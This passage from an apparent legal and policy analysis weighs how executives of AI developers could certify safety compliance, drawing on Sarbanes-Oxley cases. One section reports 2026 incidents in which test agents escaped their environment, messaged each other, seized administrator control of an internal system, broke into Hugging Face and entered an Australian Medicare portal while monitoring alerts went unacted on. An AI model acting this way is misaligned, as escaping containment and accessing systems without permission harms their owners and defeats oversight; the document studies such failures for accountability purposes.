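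The fourth problem is that the system people use may not be the one the officer certified. Accounts for 2026 describe a year that is over, but a developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or adjust its safeguards the week after the officer signs. Outsiders can also change a model if anyone can download its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo attempts to make such models forget dangerous knowledge. The officer can partly address this by stating the version and date, but the reader then has to find out whether that version is still the one in use.

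### A statement signed on 31 July 2026

Suppose that OpenAI's chief executive had signed a certification on 31 July 2026 covering the year so far. OpenAI knew by then that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By its own account, it did not yet know that another agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files behind a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

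No law required OpenAI to make such a certification. SB 53 does not require a signature, the laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so it had no reports to certify under section 302. The example tests the wordings against known facts and does not suggest that anyone at OpenAI signed a false statement.

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from a technical report by OpenAI and its public updates in July. The dates for Australia come mainly from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline.

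| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal system; the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
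| 5 July | Staff find that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of that system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI tells the public that it has found nothing else as severe or as large |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare incident |
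| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency responsible |

#### "The company followed its safety framework"

The compliance statement would have been hard to fault. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt mainly with the safeguards a model needs before the company deploys it, and required safeguards during development only at the highest level of capability. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A lawyer could argue that a model's escape from its test environment shows a failure of the security the framework calls for, but another could answer that the framework hardly covered such tests.

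OpenAI had not settled the question itself. On 28 July it said that, once its review was complete, it would take the matter to its internal safety advisers and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework. An officer who signed three days later would have done so before hearing from those advisers. The Medicare incident would have changed little, because it raises the same doubt about whether the framework covers internal training and tests. An officer might therefore have truthfully certified compliance despite the two most serious known failures of the summer.

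#### "The controls behind the framework worked"

This statement would have been false on 31 July, and the chief executive would have known it. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to keep models off the open internet, and by 20 July it knew that models had got out. The chief executive would have had to list Hugging Face as an exception.

Even with that exception, the statement would have been false because of the Medicare portal. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, that its models had accessed Australian government sites in unauthorised ways. The chief executive did not know this in July, so he could have truthfully signed a statement qualified by "to my knowledge". Without that qualification he would have signed a false statement in good faith, and few executives would agree to wording that exposes them to that.

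It is harder to say whether the monitoring control worked, because that depends on what the company meant the control to do. On 27 June the monitoring software raised an alert, and staff correctly traced the activity to agents in a test but advised that the test could continue. A more serious alert on 5 July led to a real response, but according to OpenAI's technical report the significance of the agents' messages to one another was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. The control worked if it was defined as raising an alert, but it failed twice if it included getting the alert to someone with the authority and the information to stop the tests.

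Sub-certifications might not have helped if the form covered only serious incidents. The head of incident response, signing for the quarter that ended on 30 June, would have had a three-day-old alert that his own staff had judged tolerable, and he could honestly have left it out. A form covering every case in which a model had gone beyond its intended limits, whatever the staff decided about it, would have required him to mention the alert. That might have brought it to senior people's attention a week before the agents reached Hugging Face, though this is a judgment made in hindsight.

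#### "I made this inquiry and found nothing contrary"

The chief executive's report would depend on what he asked staff. If he had asked only whether they knew of anything else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, he could have truthfully reported that they did not. OpenAI said much the same publicly on 28 July.

If he had asked for every case in which a model had entered an outside system without permission, he could not have reported that there were none. OpenAI already knew that models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. An honest statement would have listed these and disclosed that staff were still reviewing earlier activity and could not yet vouch for June.

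That statement would have been true on 31 July, and the discovery in August would not have made it false. Readers would have learned from it that nobody had finished checking the month in which the Medicare incident happened. The other two wordings have no natural place for such an admission. But the inquiry would not have uncovered the incident any sooner. OpenAI found it by searching "billions" of training and test runs, and a chief executive's conversations with his managers could not replace that search.

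If a rule had required the officer to finish the search before signing, the certification would have been months late. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A dated statement that lists what is unfinished seems more useful than a complete one issued after the news is public.

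The statement would also have been out of date by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident. The company took about four more weeks to tell the Australian government, and Kwon later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A yearly certification would not have shortened the delay, because the officer would have had no reason to reopen a statement that was true when he signed it. A duty to correct the statement within a fixed number of days might have shortened the delay, and the FRONTIER Act would put such a duty on outside reviewers, with a limit of seven days.

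Corrections would probably have to continue after the first notice. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's statement later that month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. An officer who had certified the first account would have needed to describe the search behind it so that readers could tell whether its findings were early or final.

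### Would it become a box-ticking exercise?

Critics of officer certification can fairly object that companies would turn it into paperwork. Homewood and colleagues worry that outside compliance reviews could likewise become "mere box-ticking exercises" where commitments are vague enough to cover almost any conduct. An officer's statement might be worse, since the company writes it about itself. Lawyers would draft a standard form, managers would return it by the deadline, and the officer would sign a summary of the returns. Staff who could have been testing models would collect signatures instead.

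The controls statement is especially open to this objection. A check-in meeting after each release counts as implemented even if it is a five-person call that lasts four minutes. Once managers know which steps the auditor will check, they have a reason to perform those steps and less reason to do anything else a particular model might need.

A certification that describes the officer's inquiry, as SB 1047 would have required, gives other people something to check. If a chief technology officer writes that he "reviewed relevant materials and consulted appropriate personnel", nobody can do much with that. Suppose instead he writes that on 14 July he read the evaluation report on the final version of the model, that on 16 July he asked the head of security for every case in which a model had reached an outside system, that she gave him a list of eleven, and that he did not look at any tests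 from before April. An investigator can ask for the report, count the cases on the list and telephone the head of security, so a lie would be fairly easy to prove. His admission about the tests before April may be the most valuable part, because it shows a regulator where to look next.

The reply has limits, because an inquiry can be real and accurately described but still poor if the officer asks loyal managers only a few easy questions. Law firms would also circulate model paragraphs, and within a few years many statements might read alike. A regulator could slow this by setting a minimum list of questions, refusing statements that name no documents, and asking a few companies each year to produce the records they cite. It would need a small staff who understand the subject. SB 1047 assigned nobody to read the statements, so the objection would have been largely right under that bill.

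## What happens when a certification is false

A regulator with enough staff to read every certification would still gain little if officers could safely sign false ones. An officer's risk depends on what must be proved about his state of mind and on whether the authorities think the case is worth bringing. Sarbanes-Oxley allows long prison terms, but regulators and prosecutors have rarely punished an officer for a false certification alone.

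### Five knowledge standards

A knowledge standard specifies what a signer must have known, intended or neglected before the law punishes him. An AI developer's officer might certify that staff tested every model before release when they had skipped one. The officer could be any of four people. Ames knew about the skipped test. Brand had heard that the testing team was two weeks behind, saw the release go ahead on schedule and asked nobody about it. Cole received a reassuring briefing and never asked for the records behind it. Dunn asked for the records and read them, but a manager had forged them.

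| Standard | What someone must prove | Ames | Brand | Cole | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful falsehood | He knew the statement was false and that signing it was unlawful | Liable | Probably not | No | No |
| Actual knowledge | He knew it was false, or deliberately avoided confirming it | Liable | Perhaps | No | No |
| Recklessness | He disregarded an obvious risk that it was false | Liable | Liable | Probably not | No |
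| Negligence | A reasonable officer would have found out | Liable | Liable | Liable | No |
| Liability by position | He had the authority to prevent the breach | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless he could not have prevented it |

Brand's position under an actual-knowledge standard is uncertain because American courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, that the person must believe there is a high probability that something is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The judge gave the jury a similar instruction at the 2005 trial of Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, and the jury convicted Ebbers of fraud. The rule might apply to Brand, but it doesn't apply to Cole, who suspected nothing because he had never asked.

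### Prison terms under section 906

Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each report complies fully with the reporting laws and fairly presents the company's finances. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum penalties rise to $5 million and 20 years.

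The Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute* says the higher penalty applies when the same act is done wilfully. In criminal law, "wilfully" usually means the person also knew he was breaking the law. Almost any chief executive who knew a report was false would also know that certifying it was illegal, so the two tiers probably cover nearly the same people. Neither tier covers an officer who was merely careless.

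Congress titled the section "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to officers who certify falsely. An officer who refused to sign might therefore have been safer than one who signed. To settle the point, Senator Joseph Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, put on the record a letter in which the Justice Department confirmed that it could use existing criminal laws against executives who failed to file a certification.

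It is also unclear whether an officer could commit a crime by certifying a report with a technical defect. The clause on fair presentation covers only material matters, but the clause on full compliance has no such limit. A 2002 article in the Business Crimes Bulletin raised this question and suggested that courts would probably not treat such a certification as a crime. The same question would arise about small lapses if executives certified full compliance with an AI safety framework.

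### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, who founded the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Prosecutors brought 85 counts in November 2003 and replaced them with 58 in September 2004, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). The original indictment included three counts under section 906's wilful tier.

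The Justice Department's indictment alleged that in August 2002 a senior officer objected to signing HealthSouth's quarterly report because it contained false information. Scrushy allegedly helped devise a plan to persuade him to sign. Under the plan, the officer would become chief financial officer of a "clean" part of the company that HealthSouth would spin off, and his colleagues would promise to "not play games anymore". Prosecutors said that in November Scrushy and others sent another quarterly report with a false certification.

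On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts, although the case against him had looked strong. All five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified that he had led a scheme to inflate earnings by $2.7 billion (Reeves, *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud*). One of them, William Owens, had secretly recorded him. On the tapes Scrushy warned that everyone would go down together if Owens went public, but he never referred directly to fraud. He did not testify. His lawyers portrayed him as the unwitting scapegoat of subordinates who had inflated the share price to get rich (American Medical News, 2005).

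PBS counted 15 former executives who had pleaded guilty. In its annual report, filed the day before the verdict and quoted in a University of Wollongong account of the case, HealthSouth said that at least 17 former officers had agreed to plead guilty. Their offences included false certification. Section 906 therefore led to convictions at HealthSouth, but the people convicted worked for the chief executive.

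Scrushy could still argue that he hadn't known, even though he had signed. Congress had wanted to remove that defence, but the crime it wrote requires knowledge, so a jury that doubted that he knew had to acquit him. One verdict is limited evidence, since another jury might have believed the five finance chiefs. In 2009 an Alabama judge, hearing a shareholders' lawsuit without a jury, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to show only that this was more likely than not, whereas the prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

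The certification requirement may have done more good among executives below the chief executive. According to the University of Wollongong account, the fraud came fully to light when Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, realised that discovery was near, considered the penalties in the new Act and went to the authorities. If this account of his motives is right, section 906 helped expose the fraud even though it did not lead to the chief executive's conviction.

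### Why prosecutors charge the fraud instead

To convict an officer under section 906, prosecutors must prove that he knew the report was false. If they can prove that, they can often also prove fraud, which carries at least as long a sentence. Bloomenthal (2004), in *Securities Fraud and Sentencing Guidelines After Sarbanes-Oxley*, notes that the Act also raised the maximum for mail and wire fraud from 5 years to 20, and for wilful violations of the main securities law from 10 to 20. It created a new crime of securities fraud, with a maximum of 25 years, but five years after the Act passed, Asaro and Riely (2007) called even that crime "relatively little-used".

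Fraud charges also cover more conduct than certification charges do. The HealthSouth indictment had 18 counts of wire fraud, mostly for conference calls with investors, and 20 of mail fraud, including one for a shipment of annual reports. The earliest call was in April 1999, more than three years before anyone had to sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for fraud largely to investors' losses, so a certification count seldom adds much to the sentence.

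Prosecutors used older laws to convict the executives whose denials had helped produce the Act. Juries convicted Ebbers in 2005 and Enron's Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay in 2006, and none of the three faced a certification charge. Lay died before his appeal, and a judge then vacated his conviction.

For AI developers, a false certification could be the main offence. Accounting fraud has victims, and prosecutors can charge it as many different crimes, whereas skipping a dangerous-capability test may not be a crime and may cost investors nothing. If an officer lies to a regulator about skipping the test, the lie may be all that prosecutors can charge. Existing laws on false statements to the government cover some of these cases, but a specific offence could make clear that falsely certifying compliance is a crime.

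### SEC v. Jensen

The SEC can also bring civil cases, which don't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, considered what the SEC could do about a false section 302 certification.

Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve were the chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, which sold water-treatment equipment. The SEC alleged that Basin had recorded revenue from six transactions too early or without good reason to expect payment. In one, a customer, Thermax, ordered equipment for $860,320, and Basin recorded $642,000 of revenue over four quarters. A Thermax representative testified that the order depended on his company winning business from Venezuela's state oil company. Jensen testified that he had refused any such condition.

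Before trial, the district judge dismissed the claim about false certifications. He accepted the argument that officers violated the SEC's rule only if they failed to sign, and that false statements fell under the fraud laws. He then tried the remaining claims without a jury and found for both men.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge on the certifications. It reasoned that certifying something means vouching for it, and that nobody can vouch for a fact "about which one is ignorant". An officer who signs must have "a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". The court also sent the case back for a jury trial, so it did not decide whether the two men had certified anything false.

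That reasoning seems to apply to Cole, who signed without asking for the records. But the majority expressly declined to decide what state of mind a violation requires. Judge Carlos Bea agreed with the result but would have required the SEC to prove knowledge or recklessness. He argued that "false" implies an intention to mislead, and that the SEC's own 2002 explanation of the rule rested on laws that require at least recklessness. The majority pointed to an appeals court in New York that had required no proof of intent under a closely related rule. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* says that officers face added risk, but that exactly how much "remains to be decided".

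Lawyers still disagree about which standard of liability the rule sets. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, thinks section 302 implies strict liability, under which the officer's state of mind doesn't matter. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, read it as covering negligence. A legislature drafting an AI certification requirement could avoid the dispute by naming the standard in the statute.

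### How often the SEC has used certifications

The disagreement has lasted partly because the SEC rarely brings cases that would let courts resolve it. In a summary of the study for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), the Steinbergs report that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions over section 302 certifications from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 and 583 in fiscal year 2024.

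According to Steinberg and Steinberg, in more than twenty years the SEC never brought a case based only on a negligent certification, and it apparently brought one case based only on a knowingly false certification. In nearly all the other cases, it added the certification to a fraud claim. Its targets were mostly officers of small companies, and Steinberg and Steinberg call enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent".

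Zito had also found, in a review of the previous five years, that the SEC seemed unwilling to act without fraud or a serious accounting irregularity. The cases it does bring tend to be flagrant. At Cedric Kushner Promotions, the chief executive allegedly signed the certification without reading it, on the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president, and the case also included allegations of forged auditors' reports. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, noted that the SEC could bring the certification charge over far less serious conduct if it wanted to.

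These counts measure only punishment, and fear of a case may have made other officers sign more carefully. The SEC has also settled many claims that alleged only a negligent certification, so the threat of such a claim gives it some leverage in negotiations. But an officer of a large company who looked up the record would conclude that carelessness was unlikely to be punished. The risk has probably fallen since, because SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries fell by 30% to 56 in the 2025 financial year, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025).

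### Taking back pay

Section 304 of the Act applies even to officers who did nothing wrong. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty report came out. They must also give up any profits from selling the company's shares in those months.

In *Jensen* the defendants argued that they had to repay only if the misconduct was their own. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It read "misconduct" as referring to the company's failure to comply. An earlier House proposal had covered only officers who took part in the misconduct, so the court reasoned that Congress knew how to write the narrower rule. The court saw repayment as a way to stop officers from keeping money they hadn't earned, rather than as a punishment. It did not decide what counts as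 misconduct.

The SEC mostly ignored section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act until 2009, according to *Section 304 Claw-Backs*. Its first success under the section came in 2007, when an executive returned about $600 million in cash and options (Mondaq's *SEC Enforces a Clawback for Accounting Violations*). In July 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto. It alleged fraud by four of his colleagues but did not accuse him of taking part. He eventually returned $2.8 million (Cooley's *SEC Obtains $2.8 Million Faultless Clawback from CEO Under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304*).

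By October 2021 the SEC had used its section 304 clawback power only 15 times against executives it did not directly accuse of misconduct. The law firm Covington & Burling made that count for Reuters (*SEC Eyes Clawbacks of Executives’ Pay in Cases of Misconduct*, Insurance Journal, 2021). Gerald Hodgkins, a partner at the firm and a former SEC official, suggested "perceived unfairness" as one reason the SEC had used the power so rarely. Use then rose for a while, with nine section 304 actions of all kinds in the 2022 financial year, three times as many as the year before (*Cornerstone Research Report Highlights Rise in SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement*, Mondaq). Counts of actions leave out some repayments, because the SEC has chosen not to sue some executives who had already paid their companies back. Davis Polk's *SEC Decides Not to Pursue Clawback Actions Against Executives Who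 Reimbursed Company* describes two such cases.

In 2022 the SEC also adopted a rule that makes listed companies recover excess incentive pay after correcting their financial statements, whether or not anyone misbehaved. It covers more executives than section 304 and doesn't depend on the SEC's willingness to sue.

Clawback rules that depend on a correction to the accounts would not cover an AI safety failure, so a safety law would need its own trigger, such as a regulator's finding that a certification was materially false. Clawback would suit a developer whose executives earn large bonuses for releasing models, because it would take away the reward for releasing one early. It would also avoid a trial over what the officer knew.

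### The rats in Mr Park's warehouse

American food and drug law extends liability based on a person's position to criminal law. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a crime because he had the power to prevent a violation and didn't, even if he knew nothing about it.

The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them. Some of the shipments broke the law on labelling and quality. The jury convicted him even though it failed to convict his company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people who stand in a "responsible relation" to a public danger, because customers can't protect themselves.

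*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. He consulted his legal department, which told him the local manager was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found signs of rats. Park testified that he could not have done anything more constructive, but a jury convicted him on five counts, and he paid a fine of $50 on each.

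The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction too. It held that senior managers must seek out violations and take measures to prevent them, although a manager can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. Park had relied on his subordinates much as a signing officer relies on sub-certifications. The Court allowed the prosecution to use earlier trouble at another warehouse to show that he should have known not to rely on them.

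Sentences can be mild, but executives can go to prison even for violations they did not know about. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month terms for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company at the centre of a large salmonella outbreak. Both had pleaded guilty on the basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. One judge voted to uphold the sentences partly because he thought the men had been negligent.

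Neither Dotterweich nor Park had certified anything, so a legislature could impose this kind of liability on AI executives without requiring a signature. But a certification would help a prosecutor show who was responsible, because it names the person and can state that he had the authority to stop a release. Courts would probably require the legislature to say clearly that no guilty mind is needed, because they normally assume that a crime requires one, especially if the penalty is severe.

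### When it pays not to look

A small model with invented numbers shows why the choice of standard matters so much. Each amount is what the officer personally expects to lose, with prison and disgrace converted into money.

- A proper check costs him $50,000 in time and friction with colleagues.
- There is a 20% chance that the company has broken a safety rule, and a proper check always finds the breach.
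- If he finds a breach, disclosing and fixing it costs him $500,000, mainly because a delayed release reduces his bonus.
- There is a 10% chance that an undisclosed breach comes to light later.
- The sanction for a statement he knows to be false is $10 million.

If he checks and reports the result honestly, he expects to lose $50,000 plus 20% of $500,000, for a total of $150,000. If he checks and lies about any breach, he expects to lose $50,000 plus 20% of 10% of $10 million, for a total of $250,000. If the rule requires actual knowledge, he loses nothing by signing without checking, because nobody can show that he knew of a breach.

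| Rule | Sign without checking | Check and disclose | Check and lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge, $10 million sanction | **$0** | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Actual knowledge, $100 million sanction | **$0** | $150,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Duty of inquiry, $2 million if a breach comes to light | **$40,000** | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Duty of inquiry, $2 million if a spot check finds no inquiry | $200,000 | **$150,000** | $250,000 |

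The officer's best choice is in bold. A tenfold increase in the sanction for a known falsehood makes lying much less attractive, but it gives him no more reason to check whether the certification is true. A legislature that wants officers to check would therefore need to do more than lengthen the prison term.

A duty of inquiry penalizes the officer for signing without a proper check. In the third row the penalty is $2 million, but he pays it only if the company broke a rule and somebody found out. The chance of both is 2%, so he expects to lose $40,000 and still doesn't check. The penalty would have to exceed $7.5 million for him to check.

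In the last row, a regulator picks one company in ten each year and asks for the records of the officer's inquiry. An officer who skipped the inquiry now has a 10% chance of paying a penalty, whether or not the company broke a rule, so making the inquiry becomes the cheapest choice. The spot check works because breaches are uncommon and hard to discover, whereas a regulator can easily discover a missing inquiry by asking for the records.

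If the penalty is the same, liability by position gives an officer who never checks the same incentive as the third row does. But it also punishes Dunn, who checked and was deceived, which makes checking somewhat less worthwhile.

The model leaves out conscience and reputation, which lead many officers to check anyway. It also leaves out warning signs, though an officer who has received one, like Brand, runs some risk even under an actual-knowledge standard. A bigger weakness is that it assumes an officer either checks properly or doesn't check at all. Suppose he could make a token inquiry for $5,000 that found only one breach in ten. It would cost him $15,000 on average, and he would choose it over a proper check if the regulator accepted it. The duty therefore requires a regulator who can tell a token inquiry from a proper check.

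Section 302's duty to evaluate the controls already resembles a duty of inquiry. The SEC's record suggests that the expected penalty for a poor evaluation is close to zero at large companies, so the law may be closer to the first row than its wording implies. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment published in 2003, argued on economic grounds for a criminal penalty for recklessness. Such a penalty would have covered Brand but probably not Cole.

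### Who ends up taking the blame

A signature can put the blame on the wrong person. SB 1047 would have let a chief executive leave the signing to a subordinate, and at SolarWinds the only individual the SEC sued was the head of information security. The HealthSouth indictment alleged that Scrushy had offered to "take care of" a colleague's family if the colleague took the blame. The jury didn't convict him of anything, but a subordinate who signs might face the kind of pressure the indictment described.

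One remedy is to require the chief executive to sign, with a technical officer signing separately for the tests. *Park* suggests another safeguard. It ties responsibility to the power to prevent the violation, so a junior signer who couldn't stop a release would have a defence. Neither remedy is complete, because a chief executive can still say that his subordinates misled him, as Scrushy's lawyers did, and point to their sub-certifications. That defence would be harder to make if the law required him to record what he asked them.

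### Whether executives would refuse to sign

Good candidates might turn down a post that carried a risk of prosecution, and those who accepted might be the people least troubled by signing things they hadn't checked. This worry is serious under liability by position, where a careful officer can be punished for somebody else's forgery, but much weaker under a knowledge or negligence standard. Thousands of American companies have found executives willing to sign since 2002, though enforcement has been so light that this is weak evidence of how executives would respond to a stricter regime.

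A company can also compensate an honest officer for his expected loss, which averages $150,000 a year in the model's last row. A frontier developer could easily add that to his salary. The extra pay would not weaken his incentive to check, provided he received it whether or not he found a breach.

Harsh standards can also fail if officials hesitate to enforce them. If Hodgkins is right that the SEC considered clawbacks from blameless executives unfair, a strict rule may deter less than a milder one that regulators enforce every year.

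### Insurance and indemnity

Companies routinely protect their officers against legal claims. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a company reimburse an officer's fines, settlements and legal costs if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving its interests. Insurance policies for directors and officers usually pay for the defence and often for a settlement. Most exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final court ruling that fraud occurred, so an officer who settles may never trigger it.

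This protection could make a duty of inquiry ineffective. If insurance paid 80% of the $2 million penalty in the model's last row, the officer's expected loss from not checking would fall from $200,000 to $40,000, and he would again sign without checking.

Insurance and indemnification can't protect an officer from prison, and legislators can forbid at least some of the financial protection they provide. When the SEC settles with an officer, it normally requires a promise not to pass the fine on to the company or an insurer. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let a company indemnify its former chief executive and chief financial officer against liability under section 304, because that would have defeated the purpose of the law. The SEC's 2022 rule on excess pay likewise bars companies from indemnifying their executives. An AI law could forbid indemnification and insurance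 for penalties but still allow insurance for legal costs, since innocent officers need lawyers too.

### Problems kept out of writing

When liability depends on knowledge, every email about a problem is potential evidence that its recipient knew. Lawyers may advise staff to telephone instead, and managers may leave awkward details out of the summary they give the signing officer. A case can depend on whether there is explicit evidence of knowledge. In the HealthSouth case, jurors heard 40 minutes of Scrushy talking to a man who was recording him for the government, but he never said anything that settled whether he knew about the fraud.

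Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime under Sarbanes-Oxley, but never creating them is not. A duty of inquiry gives the officer a reason to keep records, because he needs them to prove that he asked. The law could also let a court presume that an answer was unfavorable to the officer if he should have recorded it and didn't.

A much lower penalty for breaches that the officer lists in his certification could also make managers less afraid to disclose them. In the model, reducing the cost of disclosure from $500,000 to $100,000 lowers the cost of checking and disclosing from $150,000 to $70,000. That alone would not persuade an officer who can sign without checking at no cost, but it would let a regulator get the same result with a smaller penalty for false certification or fewer spot checks. The reduction would have to be limited, or companies might break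 the rules deliberately and accept the lower penalty for disclosing it.

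## Whether Sarbanes-Oxley certification changed how firms behaved

The invented figures in the last section suggest that an officer has little reason to check his company's work if the law punishes him only for what he knew. Real officers may be more careful than that. There are more than twenty years of company accounts to examine, but certification arrived along with many other changes that could also explain any improvement in their honesty. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a regulator for auditors, limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients and lengthened prison terms for fraud. Arthur Andersen collapsed in the same summer, and boards and investors had just watched two giant companies fail.

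### The closest thing to an experiment

A clean test would require signatures only from the officers of a randomly chosen half of listed companies, while keeping auditing rules and penalties the same for every company. No regulator has tried this. The nearest thing is the SEC's order of 27 June 2002, a month before the Act, which required sworn statements from the largest companies. It covered companies with 2001 revenue above $1.2 billion, of which there were 947, according to *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005). Officers who could not swear to their company's recent reports had to explain why, also under oath. Smaller companies had no such duty until 29 August, when the SEC extended certification to all listed companies.

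For about two months, some companies were under the requirement and others were not. That is too short a time to see whether officers changed their habits. Many of the reports were also already public, so an officer who found an error could do little except correct it. *Taking the Oath* (Griffin and Lont 2003) notes that there was no wave of corrections. Either the accounts were mostly sound or the officers swore to them without finding the errors.

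Researchers therefore looked at share prices. If investors doubted a company's accounts and were reassured when its executives certified them under oath, its shares should have risen at that point. The usual measure is the abnormal return, the part of a day's price change that the stock's normal relationship to the market doesn't explain. For example, if a stock that usually moves in step with the market rises 3% on the day the company certifies, and the market rises 2%, the abnormal return is 1%. Researchers average this over many companies in the hope that unrelated news cancels out.

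### What investors made of the oath

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that, by their count, had to certify by 14 August 2002. They called certification a "non-event". Companies' share prices did not react significantly when they certified, or just after the deadline if they had missed it. According to Hirtle's summary, trading volume and volatility were not unusual either.

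The likely reason is that investors learned little from the oath. More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were in bankruptcy or had accounting problems that the press had already covered. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told a university news service, as Yeager (2007) reported in *FSU researcher*.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) examined the same order and found the opposite. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed, which usually means that dealers are less worried about trading with someone better informed. The gains were larger for companies that were under investigation, used Arthur Andersen as their auditor, or had been aggressive about when they counted revenue.

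It makes sense that an oath would do most for the companies investors trusted least, but a market rebound could also explain their shares' larger gains. The American stock market hit a low on 23 July 2002 and then rose by about 20% in a month. Investors had probably sold the shares of suspect companies hardest, so a rebound in those shares could look like a reward for certifying. Most companies also filed within the same two weeks, when their shares were moving together, so several hundred companies provide much less independent evidence than they would if they had filed at different times. A small average effect can therefore appear or vanish depending on how researchers calculate it.

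#### Price moves in either direction

Griffin and Lont thought Bhattacharya and colleagues had asked the wrong question. Certification might be good news for one company, because its accounts would become more reliable, and bad news for another, because it would face years of legal costs. If three companies' shares rise 2% and three fall 2%, the average return is zero even though investors reacted to all six. Griffin and Lont therefore measured the size of each company's price moves regardless of direction. They compared moves in the summer of 2002 with the same companies' moves around quarterly filings from 1995 to 2001.

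They also objected to the earlier study's method. The study judged whether a day's move was large against an average that included the days around certification, so a real jump would have raised the threshold for detecting it. It did not account for earnings announcements on some of the same dates. It also compared companies that filed on time with companies that filed late, although the late companies were going to file too.

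In Griffin and Lont's own sample of 645 companies, price moves were unusually large around 27 June, when the order took effect; 25 July, when Congress passed the Act; and 2 August, when the SEC proposed that all companies certify. Price moves were also unusually large around certifications filed on the 14 August deadline, but not around those filed on other days. When they removed industry-wide price moves, the estimated effect for 14 August shrank by more than a quarter and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

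A large price move does not show that investors were reassured. Griffin told the SEC in May 2003 that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. He warned that companies would have to pay more to raise money if the extra volatility lasted. The move on 25 July also reflects the whole Act, not just the requirement that officers sign.

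#### Forty banks

Hirtle's study comes closest to a proper comparison because she looked at companies the order did not cover. She studied 40 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), all of which certified on time. On the day each one certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which was not statistically significant.

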